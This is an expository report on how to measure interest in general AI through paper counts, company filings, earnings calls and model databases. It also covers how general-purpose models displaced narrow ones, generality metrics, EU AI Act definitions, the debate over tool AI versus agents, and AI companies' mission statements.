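Raman and colleagues found 2,545 papers that name general AI published since 2015, or about 250 a year. That is roughly ten times the combined yearly output of the AGI conference and journal that Brooks counted. Most academic writing that names general AI therefore appears outside the community that adopted the name. Because the search starts in 2015, it cannot show whether interest has risen compared with earlier decades. Raman and colleagues chose that year because the United Nations adopted its Sustainable Development Goals then, and those goals were the main subject of their study.

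The list of terms leaves out several common names for general systems, including "general-purpose AI", "general AI" and "foundation model". It also leaves out "superintelligence" on its own and the abbreviation "AGI", which matters only when an abstract never spells the term out. Many important papers on general systems use none of the eleven terms. For example, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a language model that could attempt new tasks after seeing a few examples, has none of them in its title or abstract.

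In *Global Research Trends in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Stamou and Kiourexidou searched another database, Scopus, for only the phrase "generative artificial intelligence" and found 22,758 papers from 2020 to 2025. This was nine times as many as in the AGI search, in a little over half the time. The two results are not directly comparable, and generative AI includes narrow systems such as programs that only make images. But it also includes ChatGPT and other general-purpose models, so any search for AGI probably misses a large body of work on general systems.

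Some of the eleven terms can also match papers unrelated to building general AI. "Strong AI" matches philosophy papers on Searle's claim about computers and minds, and could also match an abstract about a country's "strong AI industry". "Human-like AI" matches a study of whether customers prefer a friendly chatbot. "Artificial GI" could match medical research, where GI stands for gastrointestinal.

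Raman and colleagues based their main findings on 191 of the 2,545 papers, or 7.5%. They first applied a machine-learning filter that estimates whether a paper concerns one of the UN goals, such as health, education or clean energy, which left 354. They then removed preprints (papers posted before peer review), books, letters, editorials and anything not in English, which left 199. Finally, two experts read the titles and abstracts and dropped the eight papers that did not explicitly address both AGI and the goals.

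This selection largely determines what the results can show. Raman and colleagues report that writing about AGI has spread from computing into health, education, energy and public governance. But a paper had to concern a social goal such as these to remain in the sample, so one that proposed a new learning method for a general system without mentioning a social goal would have dropped out. The sample also excludes preprints, which AI companies use heavily.

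The 191 papers still show what people discuss when they connect AGI with social questions. Under the goal of peace and justice, common phrases included "robot rights" and "legal personalities" in 2021, and "criminal responsibility" from 2022. In 2024 the education papers used phrases such as "academic integrity" and "K-12 classrooms". Most of these subjects matter to people who expect to live with advanced AI or already use it, and few concern how to build it. Raman and colleagues call it premature to label all of this research AGI.

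### Building it, discussing it or mentioning it

A search for "artificial general intelligence" might return three abstracts. The first describes a robot that learns household tasks its designers did not plan for. The second discusses whether a court could hold an artificial general intelligence responsible for a crime. The third describes a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays and ends by calling it a small step towards artificial general intelligence. The count would include all three papers, but only the first reports work on a general system.

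A researcher could correct for this by reading a random sample of the papers. Suppose, with invented results, that 50 of 200 papers sampled from the 2,545 present or test a method for making AI more general. The search's estimated precision, the share of its results that are relevant, would be 25%, or about 636 papers in the whole set. Because the sample is small, the true precision could plausibly be from 19% to 31%, which would mean about 480 to 790 relevant papers.

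The sample would not reveal how many relevant papers the search missed. For that, the researcher needs an independent list of papers on general systems, perhaps from experts, and has to check what fraction of them the search found. This fraction is called recall. The corrected number is then:

relevant papers = papers found × precision ÷ recall

If the search found only half the papers on the experts' list, the estimate would double to about 1,270. Both corrections can also change from year to year. If researchers start calling their systems foundation models and stop using the older terms, recall falls, and the count could stay flat while the amount of work doubles. Precision falls if AGI becomes fashionable and more researchers mention it in the abstracts of unrelated papers, and the count could then double with no new work on general systems.

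Language models now make it practical to classify a whole literature. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used them to check 56,800 conference papers for seven features, such as whether the authors shared their code. They tuned their instructions to the models on papers that people had already labelled, then checked 160 randomly chosen results by hand. The same method could identify papers whose authors are trying to make AI systems more general. This would be harder than checking for a link to code, because a paper may not mention its authors' long-term aims.

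### From counts to shares

Coakley and colleagues also counted the papers at five leading AI conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS, the current name of NIPS), which provides a good example of a denominator. The total rose almost tenfold, from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024.

Dividing a topic's growth by the growth of its field shows whether the topic's share of the field has risen. The table below uses real totals but invented AGI figures.

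| | 2014 | 2024 | Growth in papers | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All papers at the five conferences | 1,206 | 12,026 | 10 times | |
| AGI papers, invented case A | 12 (1.0%) | 60 (0.5%) | 5 times | halves |
| AGI papers, invented case B | 12 (1.0%) | 120 (1.0%) | 10 times | none |
| AGI papers, invented case C | 12 (1.0%) | 360 (3.0%) | 30 times | triples |

In case A, it would be true to report that AGI research had grown fivefold, even though its share of AI research had halved. In case B, there are ten times as many AGI papers, but their share is unchanged. Whether case B counts as a revival depends on the question. The share is the right measure of whether AI researchers have turned towards general AI, and the raw count is the right measure of how much research on it there is.

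IJCAI did not meet in 2014, so the first total covers four conferences and the last covers five. This difference accounts for part of the tenfold growth, and a stricter comparison would exclude IJCAI from the last total.

The numerator and denominator also have to come from the same collection. Dividing the 2,545 papers that Raman and colleagues found by the 56,800 that Coakley and colleagues analysed would give a meaningless 4.5%, even though the two sets cover nearly the same years. The 2,545 come from the journals of many disciplines, and perhaps few of them appeared at the five conferences. Calculating a proper share would require running the same search on all AI papers in Dimensions, year by year.

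### Fifty years of AI documents

Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues calculated shares of this kind over a much longer period in *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They used AAAI and IJCAI conference papers from 1997 to 2017, and documents from about 1970 onwards in AITopics, an archive run by AAAI. They matched words in titles, abstracts and topic labels to categories, then assigned categories to opposite ends of several scales. One scale ran from specific to general, which matches the distinction between narrow and general AI. For each year they calculated the share of material at each end, and smoothed the results with a moving average.

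Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that the AITopics documents had moved towards specific systems. They suggested that the growing number and variety of applications might explain this. Documents about applications and industry also became more common, and they thought that these shifts might be strongly related, especially from the 2000s. Their finding fits the history of the 1980s and 1990s, when measurable problems drew researchers away from general AI. It also covers the years from 2004 to 2012, when the AGI community held its first conferences, but those efforts were too small to reverse the trend in the archive. A separate group of terms about "human-level" AI showed no clear trend.

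The conference papers support the same conclusion, though less directly. Cognitive modelling, a specialty that in 1996 included building integrated systems with features of human thought, peaked in the 1990s. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues link the peak to systems such as Soar. Machine learning was the only area that clearly rose in both the conference papers and the archive.

These results do not mean that work on general systems shrank. The shares at the two ends of the scale always add up to 100%, so one can fall while the amount of work it represents grows. If an archive grew from 100 documents on general systems and 900 on specific ones to 200 and 3,800, the general share would fall from 10% to 5% even though the number of general documents doubled. AITopics also automatically collects news stories and blog posts as well as research. If journalists began to write more about medical AI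 or personal assistants, the archive would become more specific even if research did not change.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warned against using their trends as forecasts, because some topics peak and others come and go in cycles. The warning was justified, since their data end in 2017 and within a few years language models had made general systems far more prominent.

Monett, Lampe and colleagues (2020), in *Intelligence Catalog-guided Tracking of the Evolution of (machine) Intelligence*, reused these data and added others. They analysed the titles, keywords or abstracts of 146,585 papers and the full texts of 9,879 IJCAI papers. They tracked words that experts use to define intelligence, such as "learn" and "reason", rather than names of fields, and calculated the percentage of papers that used each word each year. Several of their sources overlapped, so they also checked for duplicates.

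In the IJCAI papers, "act", "communicate", "perceive", "reason" and "think" became less common, while "adapt", "learn" and "predict" became more common. In the AITopics documents, "learn" was least common during the two periods that Monett and colleagues call AI winters. These are real changes in how researchers write, but they are not evidence about generality, because the same verbs describe both narrow and general systems. A spam filter and a general-purpose model both learn. A program may predict tomorrow's demand for electricity, which is a narrow task, or the next word of any text, as language models do. A reviewer pointed out that the study did not account for changes in the words' meanings over time, and Monett and colleagues accepted this as a possible limitation.

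### A hand-picked collection

In 2023 William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at CSET tried to avoid the limits of keyword searches by choosing papers individually. They wanted to know whether research in China matched the aim of general AI in the government's 2017 plan. They searched in Chinese and English for work in a dozen areas that they regarded as steps towards general AI, including reasoning, memory, learning from few examples, emotion recognition and computer chips modelled on the brain. They then looked for more work by the researchers who wrote the best papers. To count as one of the best, a paper needed three points. An expert's approval was worth two, and the journal's standing, the source of funding, citations and downloads were worth one each.

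CSET collected 850 papers from 2018 to 2022, by more than 2,000 authors, and concluded that China's effort to build general AI was genuine. Of these, 61 discussed AGI without addressing any specific problem. Work on what CSET defined as the components of general AI was therefore far more common than writing about AGI in the abstract, and a search for AGI by name would probably have missed much of that work.

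The study is good evidence that this research exists, but it was not designed to measure how common such research is. CSET excluded thousands of papers on routine applications such as driverless cars, drones and face recognition, far more than it kept. An earlier CSET study found 352 papers on a similar subject, but it used a machine-generated sample and somewhat different categories, so the increase to 850 does not show how much the research grew. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot reproduce the expert judgements behind the selection.

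The choice of research areas also depends on a theory of what leads to general AI. CSET assumed that modelling human thought is a path to it, and included large language models but did not focus on them. Someone who expected language models to lead to AGI would have collected a very different set of papers. Voss and Jovanović's test has the same problem, because it counts only work that fits a particular plan.

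### What companies tell investors

Counts of company documents are more recent, and the total number searched is often clear. Most large companies hold a call with investors every quarter to discuss their results. FactSet, a financial data company, searches the transcripts for "AI" and reports how many members of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, used the term at least once. *More Than 40% of S&P 500 Companies Have Cited “AI”* (Butters, 2025) reported 210 companies for the first quarter of 2025. A year later, *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”* (Butters, 2026) reported 337 out of 498, or 68%.

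| Results for | Companies citing "AI" |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 210 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 292 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 306, later revised to 314 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 331, later revised to 334 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 337 |

The number of companies in the index hardly changes, so the 60% rise over the year is also a rise in the share. The revisions have at least two likely causes. FactSet had only 485 calls to search when it first reported the fourth quarter of 2025, and it recalculates earlier quarters using the companies now in the index. This recalculation can exaggerate past interest in AI, because companies that grew large enough to join the index through the AI boom are also counted in years before they joined. Still, the revisions are small compared with the growth.

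A tally of companies that mention AI gives the same weight to a company that mentions it once as to one that talks about little else. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* instead measures how much a company talks about AI and how positively. It scores the positive and negative statements about AI in each earnings call and divides the result by the number of sentences. It classes a company as "AI positive" if its score is well above the average since 2012. The share of such companies rose from near zero in 2016 to almost 25% in the third quarter of 2025, when more than 60% of S&P 500 companies mentioned AI at least once. The two figures cover different groups, since the San Francisco Fed's includes all public companies, but the gap between them suggests that counting mentions greatly overstates how many companies make AI a major theme.

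Much of this talk is also about the future. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analyses 490,000 earnings-call transcripts. In about 95% of the sentences that connect AI with productivity, executives were referring to gains they still expected.

None of these figures measures interest in general AI, because a bank that uses AI to detect fraud counts as much as a company building a general-purpose model. *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (WSB-TV, 2026) reports a more relevant count by the Motley Fool, an investment publisher. The Motley Fool searched company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. Of 515 companies in the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, 437 mentioned AI in annual reports filed in 2026. Only Meta, the owner of Facebook,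 used language related to AGI.

About 85% of the companies mentioned AI, but 0.2% mentioned AGI or something like it, so counts of "AI" are not a reliable sign of interest in general AI. The results also depend heavily on which terms are counted. The Motley Fool's category, for example, included superintelligence, the word Meta defined in its annual report.

In a wider search of filings since January 2023, The Motley Fool found 29 companies that had used such language. Eight started in the first 30 months, about one every four months. The other 21 started after June 2025, more than one a month over the roughly 16 months before the article appeared. Fourteen companies described AGI as an opportunity and six as a risk.

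The increase in pace is large, but 29 is still a tiny proportion of the several thousand companies that file with the SEC. The total is also cumulative, so a company that used the term once and then dropped it remains in the count. The number of companies that use the term each year would be a better indicator.

Companies write their filings cautiously because they can be sued over the contents, and filings leave out much of what executives say elsewhere. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted on X in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived". A count of filings would exclude that post, and the annual report Nvidia filed that year contained no such language. Counting only annual reports would therefore understate how openly business leaders discuss AGI. Interviews and posts capture more of that discussion, but a researcher who relied on them alone would overestimate how much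 companies discuss AGI in their formal reports.

Business vocabulary also changes quickly. According to Axios' *AI terms skyrocket in company earnings calls* (2025), mentions of terms such as "agentic AI", "AI agents" and "digital labor" rose by 779% in a year. Without the starting number, this could mean a rise from 10 mentions to 88 or from 1,000 to 8,790. Many of these terms refer to AI that carries out tasks with some independence, and they cover both general and narrow products. A company could also switch from "AI" to "AI agents" without changing what it sells.

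### News stories and web searches

Traceable figures on AGI are harder to find for news coverage and web searches than for company documents. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of how *The New York Times* wrote about AI over thirty years, including readers' likely hopes and concerns. But that study covered AI as a whole and appeared long before ChatGPT.

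Copies of the same article are a particular problem in news counts. The Motley Fool's article, for instance, appeared on the website of WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, under an arrangement that supplies the same stories to many outlets. A database that includes every copy would count one writer's article many times. The reports of Numenta's founding in 2005 would have had the same effect. Counting each distinct article once better measures journalists' interest, although the number of copies may better measure how many readers saw the story.

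Google Trends, the usual source for web searches, reports a term's share of all searches in a given place and period, rescaled so that the highest point is 100. It does not publish the number of searches. If a term's share rises from one in a million to a peak of four in a million while total searches double, the index rises fourfold, from 25 to 100, although people searched for the term eight times as often. The index therefore already accounts for growth in total searches, but a term that few people look up can still score 100.

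In the United States, "AGI" also stands for "adjusted gross income", a figure people need when they file their tax returns, so a graph of American searches for "AGI" mixes interest in machine intelligence with tax-season searches. Counting only searches for "artificial general intelligence" avoids this but misses people who type only the abbreviation, and probably misses more of them as the abbreviation becomes better known. Even a perfect count would not separate the few who want to build AGI from students, investors and people worried about their jobs.

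## Have general systems displaced narrow ones?

Unlike counts of papers and company filings, the range of tasks AI systems can do does not depend on the words people use for their work, so it is a separate indicator. General-purpose models now dominate language research and account for most of the largest training projects. Narrow systems still lead in parts of science and remain common in business, although many of them now contain a general model.

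### From one model per task to one model for many

Until the late 2010s, a team usually began with one task and collected examples of it with the correct answers. To build a program that sorted customers' complaints by subject, the team would have several thousand complaints labeled by hand, train a model on most of them, and test it on the rest. The finished model could only sort complaints, so to detect spam the team had to start again with new examples and a new model.

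Pre-training reversed this order. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of unlabelled text. The training program hides a word, often the next one, and has the model predict it. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more likely. Because the hidden word is itself the right answer, the amount of training material no longer depends on how much people can label. Developers or users apply the model to particular tasks only after this training.

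At first this second stage still produced narrow systems. Developers fine-tuned Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT, both from 2018, by training them further on a smaller set of labelled examples, which produced a separate copy of the model for each task. With GPT-3, in 2020, users could skip fine-tuning and type a few examples into the prompt, which left the model's parameters unchanged. By 2022 developers were also training models on written requests and good responses to them, so that users could simply ask for what they wanted.

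### One task, two methods

Translation has been through all of these changes. Under the older method, a team built an English–French translator by training a model on a large collection of sentences in both languages, such as the records of the Canadian parliament. A hundred languages form 9,900 ordered pairs, and most pairs have few translated texts. Translating everything through English reduces the number of models to 198, but a mistake in the first step carries over into the second.

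In 2016 Google researchers trained a single translation model on many language pairs at once, with a marker at the start of each sentence to specify the output language. The model could even translate from Portuguese to Spanish without having seen any examples of that pair. It was much broader than its predecessors but still narrow AI, since it could only translate.

General-purpose models learned to translate as a by-product. OpenAI tried to keep other languages out of the training text for GPT-2 (2019), but about 10 megabytes of French got through. The model's translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. About 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English. OpenAI scored GPT-3's translations by their overlap with human ones, with 100 meaning a perfect match. Given a few examples, GPT-3 scored 39.2 from French to English,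 against 35.0 for the best specialised system OpenAI listed. From English to French it scored 32.6, against 45.6 for the best specialised system. Users of later models can ask for a translation in formal French, then ask for an explanation of a pun and a version half as long.

Narrow work also influenced general systems. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of these models, for translation in 2017. Our World in Data's *Language-based AI systems have grown rapidly in recent years* cites the transformer as the main reason for the growth in language systems. This lends some support to the researchers who argued in the 1980s and 1990s that narrow work would eventually contribute to general AI.

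Translation products still exist, though developers now use general-purpose models to build them. In 2024 Google used one such model, PaLM 2, to add 110 languages to Google Translate, which is still a narrow product to its users. Someone who counted only products would therefore miss the large change in the models inside them.

### How to measure generality

Researchers usually evaluate a system with benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems that each produce a score for one task. This worked well when each system had one task. *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) contrasts this approach with ability-oriented evaluation, which describes a system by its general abilities, such as reasoning about quantities, and uses that description to predict its performance on other tasks.

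Five years later, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, proposed a way to separate generality from overall capability. They consider a system fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. Let h be the difficulty of a task and ψ(h) the fraction of tasks of that difficulty that the system solves. Then:

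- capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh
- difficulty-weighted successes: M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh
- spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²)
- generality: 1/S

Capability is the area under the curve of successes. M is larger when more of those successes are on difficult tasks. If two systems have the same capability, the one with the larger M must have failed more of the easy tasks, and under the formula it has a larger spread and lower generality.

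Suppose a test has puzzles of difficulty 0 to 10, with half about numbers and half about words at every difficulty. A specialist solves all the number puzzles and none of the word puzzles. A generalist solves 90% of both kinds up to difficulty 5, and 10% of the harder ones.

| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, difficulty 0 to 5 | 50% | 90% |
| Solved, difficulty 5 to 10 | 50% | 10% |
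| Capability Ψ | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 |
| M | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 0.9 × 12.5 + 0.1 × 37.5 = 15 |
| Spread S | √(50 − 25) = 5 | √(30 − 25) ≈ 2.24 |
| Generality 1/S | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Both systems solve half of the puzzles, so their average scores are the same, but the second is more than twice as general. A system that solved every puzzle up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it would have a spread of zero and infinite generality, even if a child could solve puzzles of difficulty 5. Generality in this sense does not measure how close a system is to human level.

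Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to 48 people and 12 computer programs that had to complete series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet scored high on capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed easy ones that followed other patterns.

The result depends on the choice of tasks and on how the researcher measures difficulty. If the test above had only number puzzles, the specialist would solve all of them and count as perfectly general. The researcher must decide what counts as a broad set of tasks before the formula can measure breadth.

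A later method replaces the single scale of difficulty with many. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 test questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. The amount of work has its own scale because a question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but needs no more mathematical ability.

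A system's score on each scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. If a system scores 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the system will probably fail because its second ability is too low. An average score cannot support this kind of prediction. Zhou and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition does not show which problems it will solve, and is a poor guide to its results on other mathematics tests. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the 18 scales predicted success or failure on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o.

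Zhou and colleagues tested only large language models, 15 in total, so their scores cannot show how much broader AI has become since 2010. The best available data on that change are cruder.

### The mix of models

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models, classified by domain, such as language, vision, games or biology. By June 2026 it had 3,545 models. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which explains how the organisation selects models, gives 131 language models and 152 vision models for 2010 to 2018, and 1,801 and 536 since then. Language models went from slightly fewer than vision models to more than three times as many. Part of this change may be due to Epoch AI's less thorough coverage of the earlier period.

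The largest models changed even more. Epoch AI calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, which is roughly the scale of GPT-3. The first two, in 2017, were versions of AlphaGo and could play only Go. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) counted 81 large-scale models by April 2024: 69 language models, 5 that handled both language and images, and 7 that used no language. They found no game-playing models besides the two versions of AlphaGo.

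Six months later, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 221 models. Of these, 198 used language, and 30 of those also handled images. The share using language had stayed at about nine in ten, while the share combining language with images had more than doubled, from 6% to 14%. The comparison is rough because the later total seems to include 94 models whose computing power Epoch AI could not confirm.

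Like the conference subfields, these domains mix general and narrow systems. Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, puts translation tools and programs that detect emotion in text in the same category as chatbots. Rahman and colleagues include models that predict protein sequences among their language models, but they report that most of the language models are for tasks such as chatting and following written instructions. That is a much better sign of breadth than the label "language". Most large-scale training therefore probably now goes into general systems, though the exact proportion is unknown.

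### A new category in law

European legislators faced the same shift. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI largely by its use, with stricter rules for screening job applicants, for example, than for filtering spam. It had no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, as Linklaters' *European Parliament reaches deal on AI Act* notes. Coulter and Mukherjee, in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, found the word "chatbot" only once in the proposal's 108 pages.

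A model that can screen applicants, filter spam and write poems does not fit a law of this kind. Some governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT made it urgent. According to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Slovenia suggested separate treatment for general-purpose AI in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, while it held the presidency of the Council of the EU. The Council added provisions in December 2022, and Parliament proposed a regime for foundation models in June 2023.

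The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". As a rough guide, the Act's preamble includes models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data by a method like next-word prediction (Taylor Wessing, *EU AI Act*). The Commission published a different test in July 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model must be trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters but less than 10²³ FLOP of training compute, would meet the preamble's criteria but not the Commission's.

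A model needs more than computing power to fall within the category. PYMNTS reports that a model trained only to transcribe speech does not qualify even at 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. But the category is also wider than general AI in the usual sense, because a large image generator can qualify, whereas Morris and colleagues list one such generator, Dall-E 2, as narrow in their grid.

The law is evidence that general systems had become too important to regulate one use at a time, but not that anyone was trying to match human intelligence, since the definition makes no comparison with people.

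### Where specialists persist

AlphaFold is a good reason to doubt the claim in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) that efforts on narrow AI were largely complete by 2016. DeepMind's program predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The second version, in 2020, was accurate enough to replace months of laboratory work in many cases, and in 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

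AlphaFold 2 has 93 million parameters, about one 1,900th as many as GPT-3. Malik's *70 Years of AI* analyzes 3,305 models in Epoch AI's database up to 2025. Biology is the second-largest domain in that analysis, with 12% of the models, after language with 47%. Almost all of the biology models are small or medium-sized, so a count of large-scale models leaves out most of one of the most productive areas of narrow AI. GraphCast, which forecasts weather, is another small, specialized system from Google DeepMind.

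Even the full database probably understates the number of narrow systems by a wide margin. Epoch AI requires reliable documentation of a model, and a bank has no reason to publish its fraud detector, nor a factory its system for spotting cracked bottles. Such systems are cheap to run, and their owners can test them thoroughly on their single task. The data are good evidence that general systems dominate the best-known and most expensive work, but not that narrow systems have become less common.

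In many fields, general and narrow systems are now hard to separate. Developers can take a general model and fine-tune it for law, medicine or customer service. Malik found 55 documented models built on Llama 2, a family of general-purpose models that Meta released for anyone to download in 2023. A legal assistant built this way may be a narrow product but keep most of the general model's abilities.

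It is also unclear how much this specialisation helps. In 2023 Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 carefully designed prompts, a method they called Medprompt, and it answered 90.2% of a set of American medical licensing questions correctly. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which had extra medical training, had scored 86.5%. The next year Google's Med-Gemini, a general model with medical fine-tuning and access to web search, reached 91.1%. All three systems were built on general-purpose models, so the question was how much to adapt them.

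Zhang and colleagues propose making this combination a goal. Their "specialized generalist" would outperform 90% of skilled people in at least one domain and at least match an unskilled person at nearly everything else. They add a "broad" column between the narrow and general ones in Morris and colleagues' grid, with three stages. A system is expert in one domain at the first stage, competent at about 20% of everyday tasks at the second, and proficient at about 90% at the third. They base the 20% on the rule of thumb that a fifth of causes produce four-fifths of effects, reasoning that a fifth of all skills should be enough for most situations. They give no evidence that skills follow this rule.

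Zhang and colleagues propose specialisation as a step towards expert-level AGI, the final stage of their plan. They argue that high performance in one valuable field would produce useful training data and bring practical benefits sooner. A company that followed their plan could spend years selling medical software while aiming at AGI.

### Should developers prefer narrow AI?

Some people want narrow systems to persist for safety reasons. A narrow system can produce only limited kinds of output, so AlphaFold can get a protein structure wrong, but it cannot write a computer virus or deceive its user. Developers can also test a system more completely when it has only one task, and can often contain its failures. If narrow systems can also deliver most of what people want from AI, such as new medicines and better forecasts, general systems add risk for little extra benefit.

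An older version of the argument concerns autonomy more than breadth. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended "tool AI" that works like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves a person to decide whether to take it. An agent, by contrast, acts on its own to reach a goal. A chatbot that only answers questions can be a very general tool, while a program that trades a single currency is a narrow agent. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, combined the two ideas. He argued that the greatest danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and that developers should build powerful tools without that combination.

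In October 2025 the same institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. The statement contrasts superintelligence with innovative AI tools, which it describes as something that could bring great benefits to health and prosperity. The prohibition would permit general-purpose models below the level of superintelligence, so the statement is not a call to return to narrow AI.

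One objection is that tools will lose to agents in the market. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that an agent is more useful because it does not wait for a person to approve each step, and that it can learn better by choosing its own data and experiments. The rapid move from chatbots to agents that write and run software fits this prediction. A similar argument applies to breadth, since a system that translates contracts does better if it understands law. These are good reasons to expect that developers will not choose narrow tools voluntarily, but they do not show that such tools would be less safe. Supporters of a prohibition can use the same reasons to argue that one is necessary.

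Others doubt that tools are safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that people can check a route on a map, but might be unable to check a complicated plan from a system much more intelligent than they are. People can also use narrow systems to do serious harm. In 2022, researchers at an American drug-discovery company reported that they had changed a program that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it looked for them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Being narrow limits what a system can do by accident or without instruction, but protects much less against deliberate misuse.

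A prohibition would also need a limit that inspectors could check, and countries would have to be willing to observe it when their rivals might not. The October statement sets no technical threshold. The EU's definition combines computing power with the range of things a model can do, which suggests that a workable line between narrow and general models is possible. A line between general-purpose models and superintelligence would be harder to draw, because the same training that makes a model better at ordinary work can bring it closer to the forbidden level, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

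Much of the disagreement depends on what narrow systems can achieve. AlphaFold is the best evidence that they can solve important scientific problems, but predicting protein structures was an unusually suitable task because the question was precise and there were about 170,000 known structures to train on. Many other problems have neither a precise question nor comparable data.

### Cheaper products or human-level AI?

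Cost alone can justify building a general-purpose model. Suppose that building a separate system for each task costs $100,000, mostly for collecting and labelling examples, and that adapting an existing general model costs $10,000, a saving of $90,000 per task. The most expensive model in Malik's analysis cost about $388 million to train. At these invented prices, it would pay for itself after about 4,300 tasks across all the companies that use it, which is a small number for a model with thousands of business customers.

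A general-purpose model is therefore direct evidence of work on general systems, but only weak evidence of an aim to build general, human-level AI. The evidence is weakest for companies that adapt someone else's model. A firm that fine-tunes Llama 2 to answer questions about insurance wants an insurance product, and would probably use a narrow model if that were cheaper.

The evidence of renewed interest in general AI is stronger when developers fund general abilities that no customer has asked for. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single model trained on 604 tasks. Unlike DeepMind's earlier Atari players, each trained for one game, Gato used the same parameters to play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. It was worse than specialist systems at many of these tasks, and nobody was selling a product that needed all of them. A company that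 wanted only cheaper narrow products would have had little reason to build Gato. With only 1.2 billion parameters, it was too small to stand out in a count of the largest models.

Most of the largest models fall between these cases. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had identified more than 30 models, from several developers, trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of GPT-4. Each new model can serve existing customers better and be a step towards human-level AI, so the models look much the same whichever goal their developers care about more.

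## What do companies and governments say they are trying to build?

Companies' and governments' statements are more direct evidence of their aims than the systems they build. Most leading AI companies now say they are working towards AGI or something beyond it, though several avoid the name. Governments have mostly declared other aims, such as economic growth and scientific discovery, and the clearest official proposal to build AGI came from an American commission that can only give advice. Such statements are easy to make, so they are better evidence when the same organisation has also signed contracts, moved senior staff or published tests that would make little sense unless it meant what it said.

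### Mission statements

The wording below comes from the organisations themselves or from their leaders.

| Organisation | Date | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010s | "solve intelligence" |
| OpenAI | April 2018 | to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |
| Anthropic | by 2024 | to "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
| Meta | January 2024 | to "build general intelligence" and release it openly |
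| Meta | July 2025 | "personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| Microsoft | since 2015 | to "empower every person and every organization on the planet to achieve more" |
| Microsoft's superintelligence team | November 2025 | "humanist superintelligence" |
| Amazon | since the 1990s | to be "Earth's most customer-centric company" |
| xAI | July 2023 | to "understand the true nature of the universe" |
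| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | to "unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity" |
| Alibaba | February 2025 | AGI, as the first goal of its AI work |

Fortune (2021) described AGI as DeepMind's stated goal when the AI boom was still in narrow products, although the company's slogan does not mention AGI. Google DeepMind, formed when the company merged with Google Brain, says on its website that AGI could bring one of the greatest transformations in history. It describes its staff's task more modestly, as building "the next generation of AI systems".

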